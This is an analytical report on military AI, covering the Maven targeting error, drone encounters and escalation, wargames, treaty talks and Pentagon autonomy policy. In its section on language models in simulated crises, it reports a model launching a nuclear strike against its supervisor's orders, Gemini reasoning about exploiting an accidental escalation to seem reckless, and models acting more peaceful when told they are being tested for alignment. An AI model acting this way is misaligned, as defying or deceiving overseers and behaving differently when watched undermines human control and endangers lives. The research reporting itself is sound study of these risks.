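It is harder to say how much of the haste came from AI. Maven made it practical to assemble a very long list quickly, but people decided to attack so many places on the first day. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. The review-time figures support this general warning, but it is not evidence about what happened at Minab. To establish that, investigators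 would need records showing, for example, when the school was added to the first-day list, who opened its file and for how long, and whether Maven displayed the age of the data.

### Could better-connected AI have flagged the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites and search public information about each, which is more than a human staff can do. It could have detected the new entrances and the sports field, or found the school's listing online. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for people to review.

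An automatic check could shorten the review, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list have become schools, clinics or homes. The check flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, which leaves reviewers with about 59 sites to examine. At two hours per site, ten teams would finish in about 12 hours, compared with more than eight days for the whole list. The one wrong target that the check missed would remain on the list.

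The information also has to reach the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge is giving a model current, accurate data. An AI system without access to the analyst's 2019 note would have had to rediscover the school from images or the internet. An ordinary link between the two databases could have alerted the target developers to the note without any AI.

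Public information can also be wrong or deliberately misleading. Hegseth has accused Iran of firing missiles from schools, and an enemy that knew about the check could mark a weapons depot as a school on a public map. A match with a school should therefore lead to a closer look, but automatically removing the site from the list would not be safe.

Someone has to take that closer look, and Shanahan says the military let its targeting profession decline during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. Software that narrows 1,000 files to 59 would make a small staff more useful, as long as it has enough people to review those 59.

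There is still little evidence from real operations that Maven protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the Americans introduced AI there, though the timing alone does not prove that AI was the cause. Early Maven also lacked the language models of the 2026 version and was not designed to check target lists for schools.

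After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Such software could check every entry each night and warn staff when a site seems to have changed. But CENTCOM's commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the war. Another warning would have saved the school only if someone had been required to resolve it before approving the strike.

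## Do uncrewed systems and AI advice make unintended war more likely?

The strike on the Minab school was a mistake made during a war that the United States and Israel had deliberately started. Drones and drone boats also encounter foreign forces in peacetime, when a mistake could start a war that neither side wanted. This has not yet happened, and experiments suggest that military officers recommend milder retaliation for the loss of an uncrewed system than for the loss of a crew. But uncrewed systems may also make encounters more frequent, and the language models that military staffs have begun to use can give aggressive and inconsistent advice in simulated crises.

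### Why the risk could go either way

Suppose an uncrewed boat heads straight for a warship. It could be a survey boat with a jammed rudder, a spy boat taking photographs or a floating bomb. The warship's captain can radio a crewed vessel and ask what it is doing, but there may be nobody to reply for this boat. If its software has failed, even its owner may not know why it is heading for the warship. The captain may have only a minute or two to decide, and letting a bomb get close could kill much of the crew.

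States may take more risks with uncrewed systems because a failed mission kills no one on their own side. Combat at machine speed could give people less control over escalation and, as CNAS (2021) warned, make a war harder to end. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the worry that defence planners will rely on brittle AI advice.

The absence of a crew could also make unintended war less likely, an effect the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones*. He argues that an attack on a drone makes leaders less angry than an attack on a crew and gives them less reason to attack the other side's forces. With no prisoners or funerals, a government can also keep the loss quiet. A leader who wants to retaliate can destroy a drone without killing anyone, which is the "half-rung" on the escalation ladder that Shugart described.

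Both arguments can be right. Lin-Greenberg himself expects drones to cause more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. The risk of war depends on how the two effects combine:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each incident escalates

Uncrewed systems could make escalation more frequent even if each incident is less likely to escalate. In a hypothetical example, crewed patrols lead to 10 incidents a year, each with a 2 percent chance of escalating, so one would expect an escalation about every five years. If drones halve that chance but lead to 40 incidents a year, the expected rate rises to one every two and a half years. Most of the evidence is about the chance that an incident escalates, and much less is known about how many extra incidents uncrewed systems cause.

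### What happened after real encounters

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, just as the American survey ship Bowditch was about to retrieve it. The United States demanded it back. China said its sailors had recovered an unknown object to keep shipping safe, and returned the drone five days later. The drone was a slow, unarmed glider that collected data such as water temperature, so neither side had much at stake, and China's explanation let it return the drone without admitting wrongdoing. China would have found it much harder to explain away seizing a sailor from the Bowditch.

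The Iranian case came far closer to war. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying they could have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's remark that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" supports this. But he also said the strikes were ten minutes away when he stopped them, so the lack of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

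An Iranian commander said afterwards that his forces could also have shot down a nearby American plane with 35 people aboard, but chose not to. If that is true, the lack of a crew made it easier both for Iran to fire and for Trump to hold back.

In March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of the fighters hit the drone's propeller, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in international waters. The United States protested and published the drone's video, and the two countries' defence chiefs spoke by phone the day after the collision. American drones kept flying in the region. The Russian pilots clearly meant to interfere with the Reaper, but they may not have meant to hit it, since a collision could have killed them.

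The drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025 were much harder to interpret. About 20 of them crossed the border during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. Russia said it had no targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Poland's government thought there were too many for an accident. It called for consultations with its NATO allies, who strengthened air defences on the alliance's eastern side but did not attack Russia. The uncertainty probably helped calm the crisis, because allies could respond without treating the drones as an act of war. Such uncertainty could also encourage a government to test its neighbour's defences and blame jamming.

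In June 2026 a car-sized drone boat came close enough to photograph a Chinese warship about 105 kilometres off the Philippines. The boat belonged to Seasats, a young American company with some US military contracts, and it seems not to have been under military command. Cory Alpert, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says this was the third time the company's boats had photographed a Chinese vessel in a contested area. He argues that such pictures help attract investors and customers, so the company has a reason to seek more. China warned that close approaches to its navy risked escalation at sea.

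Nobody fired on the boat, which carried only a camera. But a Chinese captain who mistook it for a bomb might reasonably have assumed that the US or Philippine government had sent it. Better orders to either government's navy could not have prevented the encounter. Alpert's article is an opinion piece, and he partly infers the company's motives.

The clearest comparison between crewed and uncrewed losses comes from Turkey. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia took no visible action. A month later, at the same border, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two countries still did not go to war with each other. Neither did China and the United States in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance plane and the Chinese pilot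 died.

These cases support the idea of restraint, but there are too few of them to show that such encounters are safe. Five encounters without a war are compatible with a chance of war as high as 45 percent in each, at the 95 percent confidence level used in the 3/n rule. The real chance is surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from evidence other than these five cases.

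States also show this restraint only when they lose a machine, and a drone can kill people on the other side. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. NATO's discussions would have been very different if one of the drones over Poland had hit a block of flats.

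### An experiment with lost drones and lost crews

Real shootdowns differ in many ways at once, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that differed only in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

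All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also planned to send forces there to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, and they proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force, or fighter escorts for later flights.

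Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be pure luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that all three would be assigned the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35.

In a survey, 158 American military officers also chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured alive. Their five options ranged from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Deaths therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and officers seem to treat an attack on a crew as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

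The experiment has important limits. All the participants were American, they advised on a fictional country, and no opposing team reacted to their choices. Elected leaders may also worry more about public opinion than officers do. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps shooting drones down, especially if the state losing them has few drones.

Lin-Greenberg argues that governments send drones on important missions too, citing China's use of them over disputed waters in the East and South China Seas and US deployments to the Baltics. However, an opponent who expects a restrained response has less to fear from shooting down a drone. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. His results therefore suggest that drones cause more shootdowns but milder reactions to each one, though they do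 not show which effect is larger.

### A game in which the machines made decisions

Remote pilots flew the drones in Lin-Greenberg's scenario, but in a wargame published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, has published a move-by-move account of the game.

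The first moves caused little harm. Japan and the United States held an exercise around disputed islands with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China watched. Then China's AI decision system sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The Americans could not tell what this was meant to achieve, and the blockade failed.

China then used submarines, AI and drones to stop Japanese ships from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent autonomous aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot some of them down. Nobody had died yet, but Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a submarine with its crew aboard. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, and the fleets withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had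 continued.

This sequence seriously challenges the idea that destroying an uncrewed system is a small and harmless step in escalation. China's players may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship was cautious, but their opponents counted up the attacks and eventually killed people in response. Lin-Greenberg says that repeated losses could wear down restraint, but his experiment could not test this because his teams faced only one shootdown.

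RAND concluded that escalation was least likely, and mistakes did the least harm, when people made the decisions and machines were at risk. The most dangerous combination was machines making the decisions while people were at risk. In the game, the American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement and China's to the more dangerous one. The safer arrangement still had a drawback for the American side, which kept having to react to China's moves.

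RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. In the Japanese account, a misunderstood blockade and a willingness to attack uncrewed targets contributed more visibly to escalation than speed did. This was a single game, and other players might have ignored the blockade or left the submarine alone. The scenario was also set in the future, so the autonomous systems behaved as the designers and players imagined such machines would.

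### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

In an influential early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every leader chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback about its answers. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

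Those models are now very old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 later models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

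At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. News readers could easily take the 95 percent for the rate of nuclear use, which was lower but still very high:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
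|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to reduce its level of force only a quarter of the time.

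Payne also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew the change was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Neither war would have happened if it had chosen a mild action. Some players also tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini's written reasoning included a proposal to use an unintended escalation to look more reckless than it was.

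The rules partly caused the models' behaviour. Every game had a winner, and a player that made concessions could lose. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which explains some of the reckless behaviour. Unlike the models, a real leader has advisers who can object and a family who would die in a nuclear war.

Models recommended nuclear use far less often in a much larger test that gave them no contest to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. In the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

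The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of such games. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, used them in 64 percent of Payne's games. The rest presumably comes from playing against an opponent who keeps escalating, and from the pressure to win.

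### How easily the models change their answers

GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's game depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. In open-ended crises, it lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But testing the model only in open-ended crises would have made it seem almost too cautious.

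People can also push models towards restraint. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that need no technical skill. One lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
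|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Ask it to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The simulated countries took about six nuclear actions in total over ten runs without any changes, and none with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

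That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Conflict still grew over the 14 days in every version, though more slowly. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the model might have made better decisions or simply conceded more. If a few dozen words can make a model much less aggressive, an impatient officer could probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

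Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Before the sentence was added, the chance of winning affected the answers most for 17 models. Afterwards, civilian deaths mattered most for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Models may therefore appear more peaceful when told they are being tested than they would be when advising military commanders.

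Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the same wording, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some tries and something non-nuclear on others. Answers also varied by country. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack when the country was North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

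An AI adviser is of little use in a crisis if, given the same facts, it might recommend a nuclear threat one day and talks the next. Consistency is not enough either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

None of these studies shows what a government would do. No government has announced that it will let a language model command its forces in a crisis, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. The more realistic danger is that a model shapes the summary or list of options that a leader sees. Measuring that effect would require giving human decision-makers a model's advice and comparing their choices with those of people who had none, which these experiments didn't do.

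There are also few comparisons with humans. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But their own benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether experts would agree with each other more than 43 percent of the time.

### Why a US-China incident could escalate quickly

Shugart fears that the United States and China could end up at war even if no machine acts outside human control. His CNAS report gives three reasons why any incident between them could be hard to contain, whether or not the vessels involved have crews.

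An incident would probably happen near China, in waters or airspace that China claims and the United States considers international, so each side would start by believing that the other was in the wrong place. The Chinese government would see an American drone boat in the Taiwan Strait as an intruder. The US Navy has defended freedom of navigation since its earliest wars and would find it hard to accept the loss of the boat and stay away.

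The American and Chinese governments might also struggle to talk. During the Cold War, military communication links helped Washington and Moscow calm such crises. When Shugart wrote in March 2024, China had often rebuffed American attempts to restore similar links, though there had been some recent progress. He thinks China treats contact as a reward for good behaviour, so it may cut the links when both sides need them most. Contact matters more when a system is uncrewed, because only its owner can explain that it has malfunctioned.

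His most important reason is the advantage of firing first. Modern warships carry missiles that can disable another ship before it fires. In an invented example, every four ships can disable three enemy ships in one salvo. If a fleet of eight fires first at a fleet of ten, it disables six. The remaining four fire back and disable three, leaving the smaller fleet ahead by five ships to four. If the fleet of ten had fired first, it would have disabled seven or all eight of the enemy's ships. Waiting is too dangerous for either side if it believes that the other is about to shoot.

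The same pressure exists on land. China has a separate military branch for missiles, which would do the most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. American commanders would therefore want to disperse their forces early in a crisis, and China could mistake that for preparation to attack.

Faster decisions would make this worse, but the advantage of firing first is not a reason to start a war in calm times. Both governments have nuclear weapons and a lot to lose. Shugart himself notes that Chinese military writing emphasizes controlling crises. His argument is strongest for an incident when both sides already expect a fight.

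### Why so few wars have begun by accident

Shugart accepts the objection that accidents happen all the time and hardly ever lead to war, and the famous exceptions are weaker than they first seem. He points out that many historians now believe Germany wanted a short war with Russia and France and used the crisis of July 1914 as its reason, so the First World War may not have been the accident many people think it was. The Gulf of Tonkin is only a partial example. The torpedo attack was imaginary, but Shugart writes that the American defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress and the public about it because he wanted deeper involvement in Vietnam.

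The Cuban missile crisis shows how leaders can stop an accident from escalating. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy had considered attacking the missile sites if such shootdowns continued, but he held back and the two governments reached a deal. Both leaders badly wanted to avoid a war, and they had time to negotiate.

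This history suggests that an incident is most dangerous when at least one government is already inclined to fight. A stray drone is unlikely to start a war between two countries that want to avoid one, but it could give a government that wants war an excuse, or convince a frightened government that an attack has begun. In RAND's game, the misread signal caused harm after the conflict had started.

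The historical record also mostly covers ships and aircraft with people aboard, which are expensive and relatively few. Suppose each tense encounter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war. With 20 encounters a year, the chance of a war in any year is about 2 percent. With 1,000 encounters a year, it is about 63 percent. Most drone encounters are probably much safer, partly because nobody dies, and governments may come to treat them as routine. But each encounter would have to be about 50 times safer to offset the increase from 20 encounters to 1,000.

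In peacetime, a navy that has seen hundreds of harmless drone boats may be less likely to fire on the next one. But it might also be slow to recognise the first one that carries explosives, and after such an attack its captains would have good reason to shoot at every boat that came near.

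## Which rules and limits would reduce the risk?

A captain could judge an approaching drone boat more easily if both navies had agreed how such boats should move and signal. Some analysts want to extend the existing rules for encounters at sea to crewless craft. Others want international limits on autonomous weapons, or stricter review and testing by the countries that build them. Any of these could prevent some accidents. But the encounter rules mostly assume a crew, international talks have not yet produced limits, and the United States is rewriting its main policy on autonomous weapons.

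### Rules for encounters at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which built on the international collision regulations. It required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. CNAS reports that collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe but did not stop. In 1988, for example, two Soviet warships reportedly bumped American ones.

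In 2014 navies around the western Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety rules for ships that meet by chance. That year the United States and China also signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015.

Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that both the code and the memorandum appear to exclude crewless warships because of how they define a warship. In the law of the sea, a warship has a crew under military discipline. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its sailors, but it has no rule against blinding a drone boat's cameras or jamming its control link. It also forbids each side to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, though it is doubtful whether a crewless boat counts as one. Even a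 captain who wants to follow the rules may be unable to contact the boat, because it might lack a radio that works on the usual frequencies.

The same gap applied to the American Reaper drone that a Russian fighter hit over the Black Sea in 2023. According to Shugart, dumping fuel on the Reaper and flying in front of it would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if it had carried a crew. CNAS doubts that a better rule would have prevented the collision, because a state can always break an agreement.

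The collision regulations apply to crewless vessels, but their drafters assumed people would be aboard. Shugart wants new wording on lights, sound signals, distress signals, the role of a ship's master and the responsibility of remote operators. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to introduce voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. It later moved those targets to 2026 and 2032. The guidance and rules are for cargo ships, so navies would still need their own.

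### What Shugart proposes

Shugart proposes that the United States first declare, preferably with partners such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines, that its uncrewed boats and aircraft will follow the existing agreements. This step does not need China's consent. The United States would then ask China for small amendments that extend those agreements to uncrewed systems.

After that, he would seek a fuller agreement. Both sides would set radio frequencies for contacting each other's drones, stop blinding the drones' navigation sensors or interfering with their control links, and keep nuclear weapons off them. They would also notify each other when a craft had "gone rogue", meaning its owner had lost effective control of it. In a crisis, either side could announce areas where its drones would operate unarmed. Either side could suspend any of these rules except the nuclear ban.

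Shugart thinks such rules work best when the other side can check compliance, because a distrustful navy may otherwise suspect violations that never happened. CNAS's lists of what a rival can and cannot readily verify include these examples:

| Verifiable | Not readily verifiable |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and behaviour towards other ships | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Lights and markings | When the craft would open fire |
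| Visible weapons on some craft | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
| Broadcast identity and position, by comparison with radar | Which state owns or controls it |

Two of his own proposals do poorly by this standard. A rival could not readily verify the nuclear ban, and would have to trust a notice that a boat is out of control, since a government could send a boat to test another navy's defences and then report a malfunction. The notice would still give a worried captain an explanation other than an attack, and others would soon stop believing a government that sent too many false ones.

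Verification is also difficult to raise with China. According to CNAS, China tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side and wants trust to come first, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will build trust. Shugart, quoted by Breaking Defense, expected negotiations to be "a tough slog". An American declaration would avoid that problem, but he conceded it might make China more suspicious.

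CNAS tested the proposals in a tabletop exercise of a hypothetical crisis. Shugart's main conclusion is that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could help keep the situation stable. A strict rule against attacking drones would remove the "half-rung" he described, a way to retaliate without killing anyone. But in RAND's wargame, attacks on uncrewed systems added up until one side killed people in response, so retaliating against drones may be safe only if both sides do it sparingly.

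Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a scenario exercise at a CNAS workshop in Washington, part of a project that Founders Pledge supported with a $100,000 grant. The participants came from AI companies, governments, armed forces and research on AI risk, but one exercise in Washington cannot show how Chinese commanders would behave. One participant believed the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone had spent before. Even if that was an exaggeration, these proposals have had far less scrutiny than the Cold War agreements they are based on.

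### International limits on autonomous weapons

Encounter rules affect how armed forces behave but don't limit which weapons they build. Supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. A treaty could limit how long a weapon searches for targets and over what area. This would reduce what Scharre calls the weapon's damage potential, even if nobody could predict how often it would fail. Binding rules are also harder to abandon than a national policy, which a new government can rewrite within months.

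But it would be very hard to check whether states were complying. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a nuclear treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No similar instrument can show how an AI system will behave. CNAS adds that autonomy depends mostly on software, so an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled drone. An army could show inspectors the remotely controlled version and install different software after they left.

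A non-binding agreement has the same problem, but governments can usually agree on one faster, without formal ratification, and revise it as the technology changes. The United States announced a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023. Breaking Defense reports that people from more than 50 countries later met near Washington to discuss how to put its principles into practice. Such meetings can spread good testing and training methods, including to countries that would never sign a treaty. But a government can ignore a declaration without breaking the law.

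Shugart expects large numbers of autonomous weapons in the air and at sea whatever diplomats do. In a war, the United States and China would each try to cut the other's communications, so both want weapons that can work without them. He therefore thinks governments should concentrate on confidence-building measures instead of a ban.

In November 2026 the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The convention already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries supported a one-year deadline.

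The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and negotiators had removed them by 3:30. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American and Russian opposition for the outcome.

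Løvold criticizes this result and thinks supporters of a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere. The agreement does keep the talks going, and governments could still adopt the result as a binding protocol at a later meeting. But Russia and the United States can each block that too.

Countries that want binding rules could write a treaty by themselves, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, and could probably agree on stronger rules that way. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the American and Chinese systems most likely to meet in the Pacific.

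### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the reviewers must confirm, among other things, that:

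- tests have measured the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions
- engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour
- operators can understand its controls and switch its functions on and off
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review. In principle this deals with distribution shift, because a weapon approved for the open ocean would need another review before a navy used it in a crowded strait. But the rule works only if someone notices the change and judges it substantial.

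The exemptions are wide. The senior review isn't required for weapons that only attack targets chosen by an operator, or for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, the usual role of Patriot and Aegis. New systems of the kinds involved in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 would therefore generally skip the senior review, though they would still need testing and trained operators. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so software such as Maven appears to fall outside it.

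The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An enacted requirement listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, obliges the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and how long it should last. This requirement makes it harder to waive the review quietly, but Congress may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in service.

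The Pentagon says so little about the review that it is hard to tell how well it works. An older Pentagon statement quoted by Breaking Defense implied that no weapon had needed the review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver, and noted that later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also describes the department as reluctant to say which weapons the policy has affected.

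The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would protect them if it shortened testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the policy, although it may soon be replaced.

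Congress could make some of these safeguards harder to remove by writing them into law. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step toward this.

### Too few people to carry out the rules

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

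GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department had 378 reported uses of AI at the time. The military services and agencies do most of the practical work, so the office doesn't have to inspect each use. But it is supposed to provide guidance and share lessons between them, and three people can't do much of that for so many uses.

The council that should have helped them coordinate did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. Officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that they could have handled better together. The council has met since, but it still has no charter setting out who does what. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix this and the staff shortage.

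The audit doesn't link these shortages to any accident. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office may matter more for weapons, because the directive relies on that office to set testing standards and evaluate results. In a separate review, GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee weapons tests effectively if its staffing did not recover. The three senior officials could then still sign every approval, but with less evidence to support it.

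### India and NATO

Other countries are also fielding AI before their procedures are ready. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, reports that India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before fully writing down how to use it. Kreps doesn't report any accident with Akashteer, but the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns show why clear procedures matter in air defence.

NATO members set different confidence thresholds for acting on AI output and follow different operating rules. Two allied teams could receive the same picture, and one might fire at once while the other waited for a person to check it. Kreps wants common rules. For example, staff could act immediately on a high-confidence identification, review a medium-confidence one, and collect more information if confidence was low.

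This would make allies more predictable, but it would be dangerous if the confidence scores were wrong. The US Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence but was right only 25 percent of the time would have qualified for immediate action. Armed forces would first need to test whether the scores were accurate in the conditions where they planned to use them.

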